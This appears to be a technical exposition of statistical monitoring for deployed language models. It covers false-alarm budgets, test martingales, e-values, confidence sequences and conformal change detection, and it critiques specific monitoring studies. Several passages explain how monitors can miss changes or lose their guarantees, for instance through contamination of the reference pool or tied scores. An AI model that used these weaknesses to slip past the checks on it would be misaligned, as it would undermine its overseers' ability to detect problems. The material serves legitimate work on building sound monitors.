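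The per-verdict false-alarm level has to be so low because the operator allows at most a 5% chance of even one false alarm among the month's 144,000 verdicts. The union bound makes the level only slightly lower than necessary if verdicts are independent, since the actual chance of a false alarm in the month is then 4.88%. The bound is much too strict only when verdicts depend strongly on each other. In that case the operator could use a higher level, but would have to know the dependence to choose it.

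### Budgets for monitoring without an end date

To use the union bound, an operator must also know how many verdicts there will be. If the operator allows a new 5% false-alarm budget every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can be as high as 60% (46% if the months are independent).

*Alpha-spending* divides a total allowed false-alarm probability $\alpha$ across an endless series of tests. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) gives test $i$ the level $\alpha_i = \alpha\gamma_i$, where the weights $\gamma_i$ add up to at most 1. By the union bound, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$.

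If each of the 200 endpoints gets a budget of 0.05/200 = 0.00025 and hour $t$ has weight $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, so that the weights add up to 1, the first verdict has a level of 0.000125. After 30 days the level is about $4.8 \times 10^{-10}$, and an alarm would require about 2.1 billion calibration scores. With a million calibration scores, the monitor can raise alarms only in the first 15 hours. Weights that shrink more slowly postpone this cutoff, but levels with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, so any fixed calibration set eventually becomes too small to support an alarm.

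Xu and Ramdas (2020), in *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing*, treat the unspent budget as wealth. Under alpha-spending, this wealth can only decrease, so the procedure eventually can flag almost nothing, a condition known as "alpha-death". Change detection has the same difficulty. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that a change that happens late can take a long time to detect when the threshold keeps rising.

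*Alpha-investing* avoids alpha-death by earning wealth back. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, explain the idea: each rejection enlarges the denominator of the false share, so the procedure can afford more false rejections later. One such method, LORD, keeps

$$\frac{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_k}{\max(R_k, 1)}$$

at or below the FDR limit, where $R_k$ is the number of rejections so far. With a limit of 10%, each rejection adds 0.1 to the wealth.

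This works well for a company that runs thousands of separate experiments, but poorly for monitoring. LORD's FDR guarantee requires independent p-values. Xu and Ramdas use a weaker condition for their own method, that each p-value is valid given the earlier decisions. Overlapping windows violate both conditions, because an alarm at 14:00 makes another at 15:00 much more likely.

A second mismatch is that an hourly monitor tests the same hypothesis about each endpoint repeatedly as data accumulate, which Robertson and colleagues distinguish from testing a stream of new hypotheses. Suppose one drifted endpoint raises 360 correct alarms in a month. An FDR of 10% over alarms then allows 40 false ones. If these fall on 40 different healthy endpoints, only one of the 41 endpoints flagged to the operator has drifted. Robertson and colleagues propose giving each hypothesis a p-value that remains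 valid whenever the experiment stops, and correcting for multiple testing only across hypotheses. For a fleet, this means first accumulating evidence within each endpoint's stream, then choosing which endpoints to flag, for instance with e-BH.

### Hourly tracking of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues' field study shows how hard it is to judge a monitor that has no such guarantee. Their 189 endpoints add up to 42.8 years of observation, or about 375,000 hourly verdicts. A test at the 1% level would have raised some 3,750 false alarms on unchanged endpoints. The study reported 37 suspected changes, or one per 10,000 verdicts, so a false-alarm rate of just 0.01% could account for all of them. (The comparison is rough, since neighbouring verdicts overlap.)

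The distribution determines whether the threshold of 12 standard deviations above the recent mean is strict. For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding it is about $2 \times 10^{-33}$. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the best general bound on that chance is 1/145, which would allow about 2,600 false alarms in 375,000 verdicts. The actual false alarm rate is even less certain, because the monitor estimated the mean and standard deviation from a moving window of 100 overlapping comparisons.

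Other details of the study suggest that many of the changes were real. They were spread very unevenly across providers, with 9 in 4.1 endpoint-years at Fireworks and none in 6.9 at OpenAI. If all 37 were noise, occurring independently and at the same rate everywhere, the probability of OpenAI having none would be about 0.3%. Two changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models. Neither detail is conclusive, because some providers' numbers may be noisier than others', and a free and a paid endpoint may share servers and therefore disturbances.

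*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, relied on persistence. It uses prompts for which a model is almost evenly split between two or more first tokens, so a slight change in the model makes one of them clearly more likely. The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two samples it compares. With two equally likely tokens and three new responses, an unchanged model will produce only one of the tokens a quarter of the time. Over five prompts, the chance that this happens at least once is 76%.

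The field deployment, which checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, used a much stricter rule. It averaged the difference from the reference sample across prompts and reported a change only if this average stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four. The rule reported changes at eight endpoints. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of them, a switch to a different model, and two others may match another entry. This is stronger corroboration than the earlier study had, but this rule has no stated false-alarm probability either, and it can't report a change until days after it happens.

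### Ten tests on one model

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor tracks several statistics of a single model. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, monitored a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, during further training. The monitor ran ten tests, checking each of five statistics of the model's internal representations for increases and for decreases. Each test was a CUSUM, a running total of deviations from normal that resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The monitor raised an alarm as soon as any of the ten totals crossed its threshold.

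Wang trained the model with three random seeds, set the thresholds on the healthy runs from two seeds and tested them on the third, rotating through all three. The combined monitor raised a false alarm on every held-out healthy run, after 60, 460 and 450 training steps. The three individual tests that Wang reports separately each raised one on only one of the three runs. Three runs are far too few to estimate any of these rates, but the combined monitor's false alarm rate must be at least as high as that of each test, because it raises an alarm whenever any of them does.

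Wang had planned for this with a union bound. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, each test could have at most a 0.5% chance over the whole run. With two healthy calibration runs, a test's observed false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so nobody could check that it met the 0.5% limit. In a synthetic experiment with twelve independent statistics and two calibration series, thresholds that produced no false alarms in calibration had false-alarm rates on new data of 4% to 58% for individual statistics and 98.5% for all twelve combined.

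Accumulation was only part of the problem, because healthy runs also differed from one another by more than the noise within each run. On one statistic, the first seed started at 814.2 and the other two near 813.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After subtracting the test's built-in allowance of 0.5, that constant offset of 2.4 standard deviations adds about 1.9 to the CUSUM at each measurement. Starting from zero, the total passes 12, the low end of Wang's thresholds, within about seven measurements, or 70 training steps, which is close to the actual false alarm at step 60. The union bound can't correct this error because it only adds up the individual tests' false-alarm rates, which were already wrong.

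The extra statistics also did little to improve detection. The combined monitor detected all three kinds of damage within 60 steps in every rotation, but it beat a simple check of the model's prediction error on held-out text in only one of nine cases, and then by a single measurement. The simple check raised no false alarms on the healthy runs.

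## Test martingales: evidence that can be checked at any time

A *test martingale* is a single running number that accumulates evidence as observations arrive. The operator can check it as often as they like, and the chance that it ever causes a false alarm stays below a limit fixed at the start. The union bound and alpha-spending instead treat each verdict as a new test and divide an error budget among the tests.

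### Betting against the null hypothesis

Suppose an operator tolerates an error rate of 5% and worries that a model's rate has risen to 15%. Someone grades each answer as right or wrong. Now imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on every answer. An error multiplies the bettor's money by 3, and a correct answer multiplies it by 17/19, or about 0.895. If the error rate is 5%, the expected factor is

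$$0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times \tfrac{17}{19} = 0.15 + 0.85 = 1,$$

so the bet is fair and the bettor has no reason to expect a profit. If the model errs more often than that, the bet is favourable.

The bettor's wealth $W_t$ after $t$ answers is a test martingale. By definition, such a process starts at $W_0 = 1$, never becomes negative, and under the null hypothesis satisfies

$$E[W_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = W_{t-1},$$

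where $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ is the filtration's record of everything known before answer $t$. If the expectation can also be lower than $W_{t-1}$, the process is a *test supermartingale*. The example is one for the broader null hypothesis that the error rate is at most 5%, because at a rate $p$ the expected factor is $0.895 + 2.105p$, which is at most 1 whenever $p$ is at most 0.05. The answers need not be independent, as long as the chance of an error, given everything that came before, never exceeds 5%.

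The French mathematician Jean Ville formulated the idea in 1939, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). Glenn Shafer's *Testing by betting* (2021) made betting the basis of a general approach to testing. An earlier version, *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), describes a hypothesis as an offer to sell any payoff at its expected value under the hypothesis. Someone who doubts the hypothesis buys a payoff, and the factor by which their money grows measures the evidence against it.

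Every such bet implies an alternative hypothesis, under which the probability of each outcome is its null probability multiplied by its payoff. In the example, these probabilities are 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 for an error and 0.95 × 17/19 = 0.85 for a correct answer. The payoffs are therefore likelihood ratios, 0.15/0.05 and 0.85/0.95, and the wealth measures how many times more probable the observed answers are at an error rate of 15% than at 5%.

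### Ville's inequality

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth first reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. *Ville's inequality* limits the chance that this ever happens under the null hypothesis:

$$P\big(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

To prove it, let $T$ be the first time that the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, and suppose the bettor stops betting at that moment. After $n$ answers the bettor then has

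$$W_{\min(T,n)} = 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{n} (W_t - W_{t-1})\,\mathbf{1}\{T \ge t\}.$$

Whether $T \ge t$ is already known before answer $t$, and the expected change in wealth from that answer is zero, so every term of the sum has expectation zero. The expected wealth is therefore still 1. Since the wealth is at least $1/\alpha$ if the bettor has stopped and at least 0 otherwise,

$$1 = E\big[W_{\min(T,n)}\big] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\, P(T \le n).$$

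Hence $P(T \le n) \le \alpha$ for every $n$, and letting $n \to \infty$ gives the result. The same argument holds for a supermartingale, because the expected wealth is then at most 1.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule in the example can be applied by counting errors. The monitor raises an alarm if the third error comes within the first 5 answers, the fourth within 16, the fifth within 27, the sixth within 38, and so on, with each further error extending the limit by 10 or 11 answers. A model with an error rate of exactly 5% has about a 3.4% chance of ever triggering an alarm.

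The false-alarm chance is below 5% because the last error before a false alarm usually pushes the wealth past 20, to about 29 on average. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, make this exact by splitting the initial wealth of 1 into four parts: the threshold times the probability of crossing it, the expected overshoot, any expected losses (zero for a martingale), and the expected wealth on paths that have not crossed. The last three parts account for the gap between $\alpha$ and the true false-alarm chance.

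An operator who commits to an end date can close some of this gap by lowering the threshold. De la Peña and colleagues test whether a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.6. Within 150 tosses, a threshold of 20 gives a 2.95% chance of a false alarm and detects the biased coin 64% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 13.15 keeps the false-alarm chance just under 5% and detects the biased coin 71% of the time. If the tosses continue after the 150th, the lower threshold no longer guarantees a false-alarm chance below 5%.

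### Why repeated looks are harmless here and not with p-values

An operator could instead recompute an ordinary p-value after every answer, which is the probability that a model with a 5% error rate would make at least as many errors as observed in that many answers. This p-value is valid if the operator checks it only once, at a point chosen in advance. If the operator checks it after every answer and raises an alarm the first time it is 0.05 or less, two errors in the first 7 answers, three in the first 16, or four in the first 28 will trigger an alarm. For a healthy model, the chance of a false alarm within 100 answers is then about 18%, compared with 3% for the test martingale.

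If the stream never ends, the p-value is certain to fall below 0.05 at some point. The number of errors fluctuates around its expected value, and these fluctuations, measured in standard deviations, eventually exceed any fixed limit. Statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s, and one called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion", but the warnings have had little effect. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

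With a test martingale, the threshold stays at 20 from the first look to the ten-thousandth, because Ville's inequality covers the entire path of the wealth. Looking early therefore uses up none of the error budget. Stopping early is also safe. If the money for grading runs out at some time $\tau$, the chance that the wealth is then 20 or more is no greater than the chance that it ever reaches 20, which is at most 5%. If the wealth is an inconclusive 8, the operator can pay for more graded answers and keep multiplying. The operator doesn't have to write down the stopping rule beforehand, but the rule may use only information in the filtration. This restriction matters when the decision to stop depends on other streams.

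### How quickly the wealth grows

A bettor's wealth is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and averages of sums are easy to predict. If the error rate is 15%, the natural logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.15 \ln 3 + 0.85 \ln \tfrac{17}{19} = 0.165 - 0.095 = 0.070$$

per answer. The threshold is at $\ln 20 = 2.996$, and $2.996/0.070$ is about 43 answers.

This estimate leaves out the overshoot at the crossing, which raises the average to about 49 answers. Half of the streams reach the threshold within 36 answers, but about 10% have not reached it after 100.

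At an error rate of 5%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.051 per answer. After 100 answers with the expected five errors, the wealth is about 0.006. Its expected value is still 1 because a few streams reach very high wealth by chance. After a long period of monitoring a healthy model, the wealth is therefore usually very low and must recover before the monitor can detect a change.

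The bettor could have chosen other fair payoffs. Shafer, following John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling, recommends maximising the expected logarithm of the payoff, which determines the long-run growth rate when successive bets multiply. Maximising expected wealth instead can ruin the bettor. At a true error rate of 15%, staking everything on an error at odds that multiply the money by 20 would triple it on average, but the bettor would lose everything at the first correct answer. If the alternative is a single known distribution, the likelihood ratio has the highest expected logarithm of any fair bet.

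### Choosing the bet when the alternative is unknown

Operators rarely know how bad a model has become. A wrong guess doesn't weaken the false-alarm guarantee, but it does slow detection. The table shows roughly how many answers it takes to raise an alarm, calculated by dividing the logarithm of the required wealth by the wealth's growth rate.

| True error rate | Growth per answer, bet designed for 15% | Answers, bet designed for 15% | Answers, best bet for the true rate | Answers, wealth split among three bets |
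|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −0.014 | may never alarm | 370 | 720 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 310 | 145 | 200 |
| 15% | 0.070 | 43 | 43 | 58 |
| 30% | 0.252 | 12 | 9 | 13 |

The bet designed for a 15% rate tends to lose money over time when the true rate is below about 9.2%. At 8%, well above what the operator tolerates, fewer than half of all streams ever raise an alarm.

One remedy is a *mixture*. In the last column, the bettor divides the initial unit equally among three accounts, with bets designed for error rates of 10%, 15% and 30%, and adds up the balances. The total is also a test martingale, because a sum of fair bets is fair. Not knowing which of the three bets is best reduces the bettor's wealth by at most a factor of 3, because the total always includes a third of what that bet would have produced from the whole unit. At a true error rate of 15%, the mixture needs about 16 extra answers,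 but at 10% it saves more than 100. Ramdas and colleagues describe the same method with a continuous range of alternatives, where the weights determine how the bettor spreads the money and need not express a belief about which alternative is true.

The other common remedy is to update the bet as answers arrive. Before each answer, the bettor estimates the error rate from the earlier answers and uses the payoffs designed for that estimate. The bet remains fair because it is *predictable*, meaning that the bettor fixes it before seeing the outcome.

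Using the raw share of errors so far as the estimate can wipe out the bettor's wealth. If the first answer is wrong, the share is 100%, and the bettor stakes everything on the second answer being wrong too. If that answer is correct, the wealth falls to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Smoothing the estimate avoids this. For example, the bettor can start the count with one imaginary error and nine imaginary correct answers. After 30 real answers with five errors, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%, which gives the payoffs of 3 and 0.895 again. If the null hypothesis is "at most 5%", the bettor must also not bet when the estimate is below 5%. A bet on fewer errors would make money on a model that errs only 2% of the time, and the monitor could then raise an alarm about a model that is better than required.

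In *There are natural scores*, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2021) objected that a betting score needs a justification tied to the purpose of a study, to distinguish it from countless mathematical possibilities. He also asked for real examples in which the assumptions of the sampling model are uncertain. The operator of a monitor can meet the first demand fairly well by designing the bet for the smallest rise in errors that would justify intervention. The second is harder to meet, because a bet is fair only to the extent that the probabilities used to set its payoffs are accurate.

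### E-values

An *e-value* is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The wealth of a test martingale is an e-value at any stopping time, even one with no upper limit. An e-value of 20 or more is evidence against the null at the 5% level, because a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

E-values can be combined by averaging or, under some conditions, by multiplying. If two graders assess the same answers and each has a test martingale, the average of the two wealths is an e-value no matter how strongly the graders agree, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. The product of the two wealths generally isn't an e-value. If the graders always agree and both use the bet from the example, the product after one answer has an expected value of 0.05 × 9 + 0.95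 × 0.80 = 1.21, which is above the limit of 1. Multiplication is valid if each new factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones, as with successive answers in one stream.

The reciprocal of a p-value is not an e-value, because if $p$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected value of $1/p$ is infinite. Shafer explains that winning $1/p$ would require knowing the outcome before placing the bet. He suggests $1/\sqrt{p} - 1$ as an easily remembered conversion, which turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of only 3.5 and one of 0.01 into 9. Greenland found this formula unnatural, and Shafer defends it only as convenient. Bets on conformal p-values use the same kind of conversion to test whether a stream is still exchangeable.

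One divided by the highest wealth so far is an *anytime-valid p-value*. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that it ever falls to $u$ or below is at most $u$. If the wealth peaked at 12 and has since dropped to 3, the operator may report a p-value of 1/12. The e-value is still 3, because the highest wealth so far can have an expected value above 1 under the null hypothesis. Procedures that take e-values as input therefore need the current wealth rather than the peak.

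### E-processes for composite null hypotheses

A null hypothesis that allows several distributions is *composite*. "The error rate is at most 5%" is a simple case, because a single bet is fair or unfavourable at every allowed rate. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to autonomous agents, including a simulated agent that should succeed in moving right with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that pays 1.1 for success and 0.4 for failure has an expected payoff of at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so it is unfavourable at every allowed probability. When wind raises the success probability to 0.95, the expected payoff rises to 1.065 and the bettor's wealth tends to grow.

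Some null hypotheses are too broad for any single bet against them to increase the wealth. Suppose the operator wants to know only whether the error rate has changed, and accepts any constant rate. A bet that pays $a$ after an error and $b$ after a correct answer must satisfy $pa + (1-p)b \le 1$ for every rate $p$ between 0 and 1. Rates near 0 force $b \le 1$ and rates near 1 force $a \le 1$, so the wealth can never grow.

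The solution is to run a separate betting game against each constant rate and report the lowest wealth. The lowest wealth is an *e-process*, which is a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution in the null hypothesis. This holds because the wealth in the game against the true rate is a test martingale, and the lowest wealth cannot exceed it. Ville's inequality therefore applies to the e-process as well.

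Suppose the bettor declares in advance the alternative that the error rate will be 4% for the first 50 answers and 20% afterwards. The model then makes 2 errors in the first 50 answers and 10 in the next 50. Of all constant rates, 12% fits these data best, so the game against it leaves the least wealth:

$$\frac{0.04^2 \times 0.96^{48} \times 0.20^{10} \times 0.80^{40}}{0.12^{12} \times 0.88^{88}} \approx 26.$$

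Since this exceeds 20, the monitor can raise an alarm at the 5% level even if the original error rate is unknown. This method, called *universal inference*, works whenever the highest likelihood under the null hypothesis can be calculated or bounded from above.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) defines an e-process more narrowly, as a supermartingale, which would exclude this example. Universal inference is not always the most powerful choice. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024), Ramdas and Wang show that for a single specified alternative, every null hypothesis, however broad, has an essentially unique e-value with the best expected logarithm. This e-value is at least as good as the universal-inference e-value, but it can be hard to compute, and the best e-values for successive sample sizes do not always form an e-process.

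Kurečka and colleagues prove that their agent monitors don't need this extra machinery. Their null hypothesis allows a range of next-step probabilities after each history, and these may change from step to step. For such hypotheses, any monitor with a valid false-alarm limit can be matched by a betting monitor that raises the alarm at least as early on every run.

### Confidence sequences

After an alarm, the operator knows that the error rate is probably above 5%, but not how far above. A *confidence sequence* gives a range of plausible rates after every answer, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ that all the ranges contain the true rate. The guarantee for an ordinary confidence interval holds only at one sample size chosen in advance.

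To construct one, the operator runs a test martingale $W_t^{\theta}$ against each candidate error rate $\theta$ and keeps the candidates that have not lost badly:

$$C_t = \{\theta : W_t^{\theta} < 1/\alpha\}.$$

The true rate is missing from some $C_t$ only if the martingale that bets against it reaches $1/\alpha$, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to $\alpha$. This argument uses only the true rate's martingale, so it needs no correction for the number of candidates, even if there are infinitely many.

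For example, a bettor could spread the initial money evenly over all alternative error rates from 0 to 1. If the model makes $e$ errors in $n$ answers, the wealth against candidate $\theta$ is

$$W_n^{\theta} = \frac{e!\,(n-e)!}{(n+1)!\;\theta^{e}(1-\theta)^{n-e}}.$$

With 30 errors in 200 answers, the 95% confidence sequence runs from about 7.8% to 24.8%. An ordinary 95% interval would run from roughly 10% to 20%. The confidence sequence is wider because it stays valid even if someone checks it after every answer and acts on the result.

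The same method works for graded scores. If each answer receives a severity score $X_t$ between 0 and 1, the factor $1 + \lambda_t(X_t - \mu)$ is a fair bet against the hypothesis that the mean severity, given the past, is $\mu$. The bettor must choose the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing $X_t$ and keep it small enough that the factor cannot become negative. With $\mu = 0.05$ and $\lambda_t = 2/0.95$, the factor is 3 for a score of 1 and 0.895 for a score of 0, as in the original example. Ramdas and colleagues consider bets of this form the most powerful known way to construct confidence sequences for bounded scores.

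### Fixed thresholds, advance bets and missed detections

The operator has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing the wealth. If they announce a threshold of 20 but lower it to 10 when the wealth approaches 12, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 10%. Resetting the wealth to 1 after it falls can also raise the chance of a false alarm, because each restart brings another chance of up to 5%.

The bettor also has to place each bet before the outcome is known. Suppose an analyst looks at 20 graded answers from a healthy model, finds the error rate above 5% that fits them best, and calculates the wealth that a bet designed for that rate would have produced. The expected value of that wealth is more than 5, so Ville's inequality does not apply to it. The same mistake is easy to make in software, for instance by tuning the bet on the same batch of answers that the monitor then scores.

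Ville's inequality does not limit missed detections. De la Peña and colleagues show that, when the wealth is a likelihood ratio and the alternative is true, the chance of a miss by a given time equals the expected wealth under the null hypothesis, counting wealth as zero on paths that have already reached the threshold. In the error-rate example, this is about 0.10 after 100 answers, which matches the 10% of streams at a 15% error rate that have not yet raised an alarm. The formula applies only to the alternative that the bet was designed for, so low wealth is weak evidence that a model is healthy. When a bet chosen without a particular alternative in mind loses, Shafer advises trying a different one next time.

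## Testing a stream for change with conformal test martingales

The error-rate bets were fair because the null hypothesis fixed the chance of an error at 5%. An operator watching a monitor's raw scores has no such number, because the distribution of healthy scores is unknown, and needs to know only whether that distribution has changed. In 2003, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman showed how to bet on the scores' ranks instead. If a stream is exchangeable, each new score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores so far, whatever the distribution. The bettor's resulting wealth is a *conformal test martingale*. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) proposed running one alongside any prediction algorithm to detect when the algorithm needs retraining.

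### Betting on ranks

The monitor starts with a pool of $n$ scores from normal operation. When the $t$-th new score arrives, it adds the score to the pool, draws a random number $u_t$ between 0 and 1, and computes

$$p_t = \frac{\#\{\text{higher scores}\} + u_t\,\#\{\text{equal scores}\}}{n+t}.$$

$p_t$ is the conformal p-value with ties broken at random. The new score ties with itself, so the random number matters even when there are no other ties. The monitor chooses a betting function before seeing $p_t$, then multiplies its wealth by the function's value at $p_t$. A common choice is $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, which increases the wealth when p-values are small. The bet is fair because its average over a uniform $p$ is $\int_0^1 \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}\,dp = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the factor is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so $p = 0.01$ multiplies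 the wealth by 5, $p = 0.25$ leaves it unchanged and $p = 1$ halves it.

Suppose the pool starts with nine scores: 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. Four more arrive:

| New score | Higher | Equal | $u_t$ | $p_t$ | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.5/10 = 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44/11 = 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.2/12 = 0.10 | 1.58 | 3.95 |
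| 0.30 | 7 | 2 | 0.50 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 0.64 | 2.52 |

If the healthy scores and the stream are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform. Given the first $n+t$ scores without their order, and every later score, each of the first $n+t$ scores is equally likely to have arrived last, so $p_t$ is uniform. The later p-values depend only on this information and on fresh random numbers, so $p_t$ is uniform whatever their values. Since this holds for every $t$, the p-values are independent. The wealth is then a test martingale, so Ville's inequality applies.

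A fixed bet of this kind takes longer to raise an alarm after a long run of healthy scores. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.19 per healthy score on average. Starting from a wealth of 1, two scores with $p = 0.01$ are enough to reach an alarm threshold of 20. After 100 healthy scores, the wealth is typically around $4 \times 10^{-9}$, and reaching the threshold takes 14 scores with $p = 0.01$.

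Recent papers mostly use the gentler bet $1 + \eta_t(p_t - 0.5)$, with $\eta_t$ between −2 and 2. This bet can at most double the wealth in one step, but the bettor can choose the sign and size of $\eta_t$ from earlier p-values and so respond to scores that move in either direction.

### The trouble with a frozen reference set

Comparing every new score with the same $n$ calibration scores seems simpler. Each p-value is still valid by itself, but they all share the error in that one calibration sample.

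The nine starting scores cut the number line into ten gaps. Averaged over possible reference sets, the first healthy score lands in the top gap with probability 1/10. If it does, the top gap is probably wide, because the highest reference score happened to be low, so the next score is more likely to land there too. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive the exact probability. If $N_j$ of the earlier $t-1$ new scores fell in gap $j$, the next one does so with probability

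$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}.$$

In the example, the probability of a hit is 2/11 for the second score after one hit and 3/12 for the third after two. Three hits in a row therefore have a probability of about 1 in 220, compared with 1 in 1,000 for independent p-values. The product of two bets with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ has an expected value of about 1.05 instead of 1, so the wealth is not a martingale. Updating the pool fixes this. To rank highest, the second score must then exceed the first as well, which happens with probability 1/11 whatever the first score's rank was.

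An adaptive bettor makes the problem worse. For any given reference set, the average p-value of healthy scores differs slightly from 0.5, and a bettor who learns the direction of the difference can keep profiting from it. With 1,000 reference scores, the difference is typically about 0.009. The best bet would then raise the bettor's wealth from 1 to 20 within roughly 6,000 healthy scores, and a false alarm is certain if the stream never ends. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which false alarms were inflated in this way, most severely with small reference sets.

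*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor on four models that screen prompts for harmful content, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The monitor compares each classifier score with a fixed set of 500 scores from benign prompts and bets with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. It starts a new martingale at every step so that earlier losses don't delay an alarm. It keeps the latest 50 martingales and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 50/0.05 = 1,000.

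Leong concedes that the study doesn't prove that the bets are fair when the monitor reuses one frozen reference set. Even if they were fair, the union bound over 50 martingales would cover only the first 50 steps, and the test streams were much longer. The evidence for false alarm control is therefore empirical. For each classifier, the monitor raised false alarms on 0.0% to 1.0% of 200 healthy streams.

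That evidence is weaker than it looks because Leong created the healthy streams by resampling the same 500 reference scores. The reference set therefore matched the streams' distribution perfectly, and the experiment had none of the estimation error that breaks the martingale. The resampled streams also never contained a score outside the reference range, which real healthy traffic would produce about once in 250 scores. Three such scores in a row would be enough for an alarm. The low false-alarm rates may well carry over to live traffic, but only a test on separate benign prompts could show that.

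### How scores after a change hide it

Updating the pool restores the guarantee at a price. After a change, the new scores join the pool, and later ones look less and less unusual beside them. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) splits the rank of the $\ell$-th score after a change into two parts:

$$\frac{T\,\hat F_T(x) + V_\ell}{T+\ell}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of scores before the change, $\hat F_T(x)$ is the share of them below the new score $x$, and $V_\ell$ is the new score's randomised rank among the $\ell$ scores since the change. Only the $\hat F_T(x)$ term carries evidence of the change. As $\ell$ grows, the $V_\ell$ term dominates, and it looks the same as it would in a stream that has not changed.

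If a change is so drastic that every new score exceeds all the old ones, the $\ell$-th p-value after the change is uniform between 0 and $\ell/(T+\ell)$. With $T = 100$ healthy scores, the first p-value after the change averages 0.005 and the hundredth 0.25. Bets with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ start to reduce the average logarithm of the wealth once the changed scores outnumber the healthy ones by about 2.1 to 1. If only five healthy scores came before the change, this average peaks at about $\log 8$. Many such streams never reach a wealth of 20, even though the old and new scores don't overlap.

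This is unlikely when the pool of healthy scores is large and the change is drastic, because the alarm comes long before the pool fills with post-change scores. Contamination hinders detection most when the reference set is small or the change is subtle, since subtle changes take many scores to detect. Shaer and colleagues note that standard conformal test martingales have no general guarantee of ever detecting a change.

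### Fair bets against a fixed reference set

Shaer and colleagues keep the reference set fixed and charge the bettor for its possible error. In their *conditional* conformal test martingale, $\hat p_t$ is the share of reference scores at or below the new one, and the bet is essentially

$$1 + \eta_t(\hat p_t - 0.5) - |\eta_t|\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

with a scaling factor that keeps it from becoming negative. By a standard inequality, the reference distribution lies within $\epsilon$ of the true one everywhere, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the reference set. When it does, the average of $\hat p_t$ on a healthy stream is within $\epsilon$ of 0.5. The charge then cancels any profit that the bettor could make from the error.

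With 1,000 reference scores and $\delta = 0.1$, the charge is 0.039. If healthy scores follow a normal distribution, a shift of one standard deviation moves the average of $\hat p_t$ from 0.50 to 0.76, far more than the charge. A shift of less than about 0.14 standard deviations moves the average by less than the charge, so no constant bet can profit from such a shift. For larger shifts, Shaer and colleagues prove that the monitor eventually raises an alarm. In their tests on artificially corrupted images, the conditional version outperformed the standard one when there were 500 or more reference scores.

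The nominal 5% limit on false alarms holds for at least 90% of reference sets, and the rest have no guaranteed limit. Averaged over all reference sets, the guaranteed limit is therefore $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 14.5\%$.

Tied scores can invalidate the guarantee. Kuang and Xia ran the published code with 1,000 reference scores on a healthy stream of scores that were 0 or 1 with equal probability. The code raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs because $\hat p_t$ is 1 for a score of 1 and about 0.5 for a score of 0, so it averages 0.75 on a healthy stream. An operator whose monitor rates each run from 1 to 10 would need to break ties at random first.

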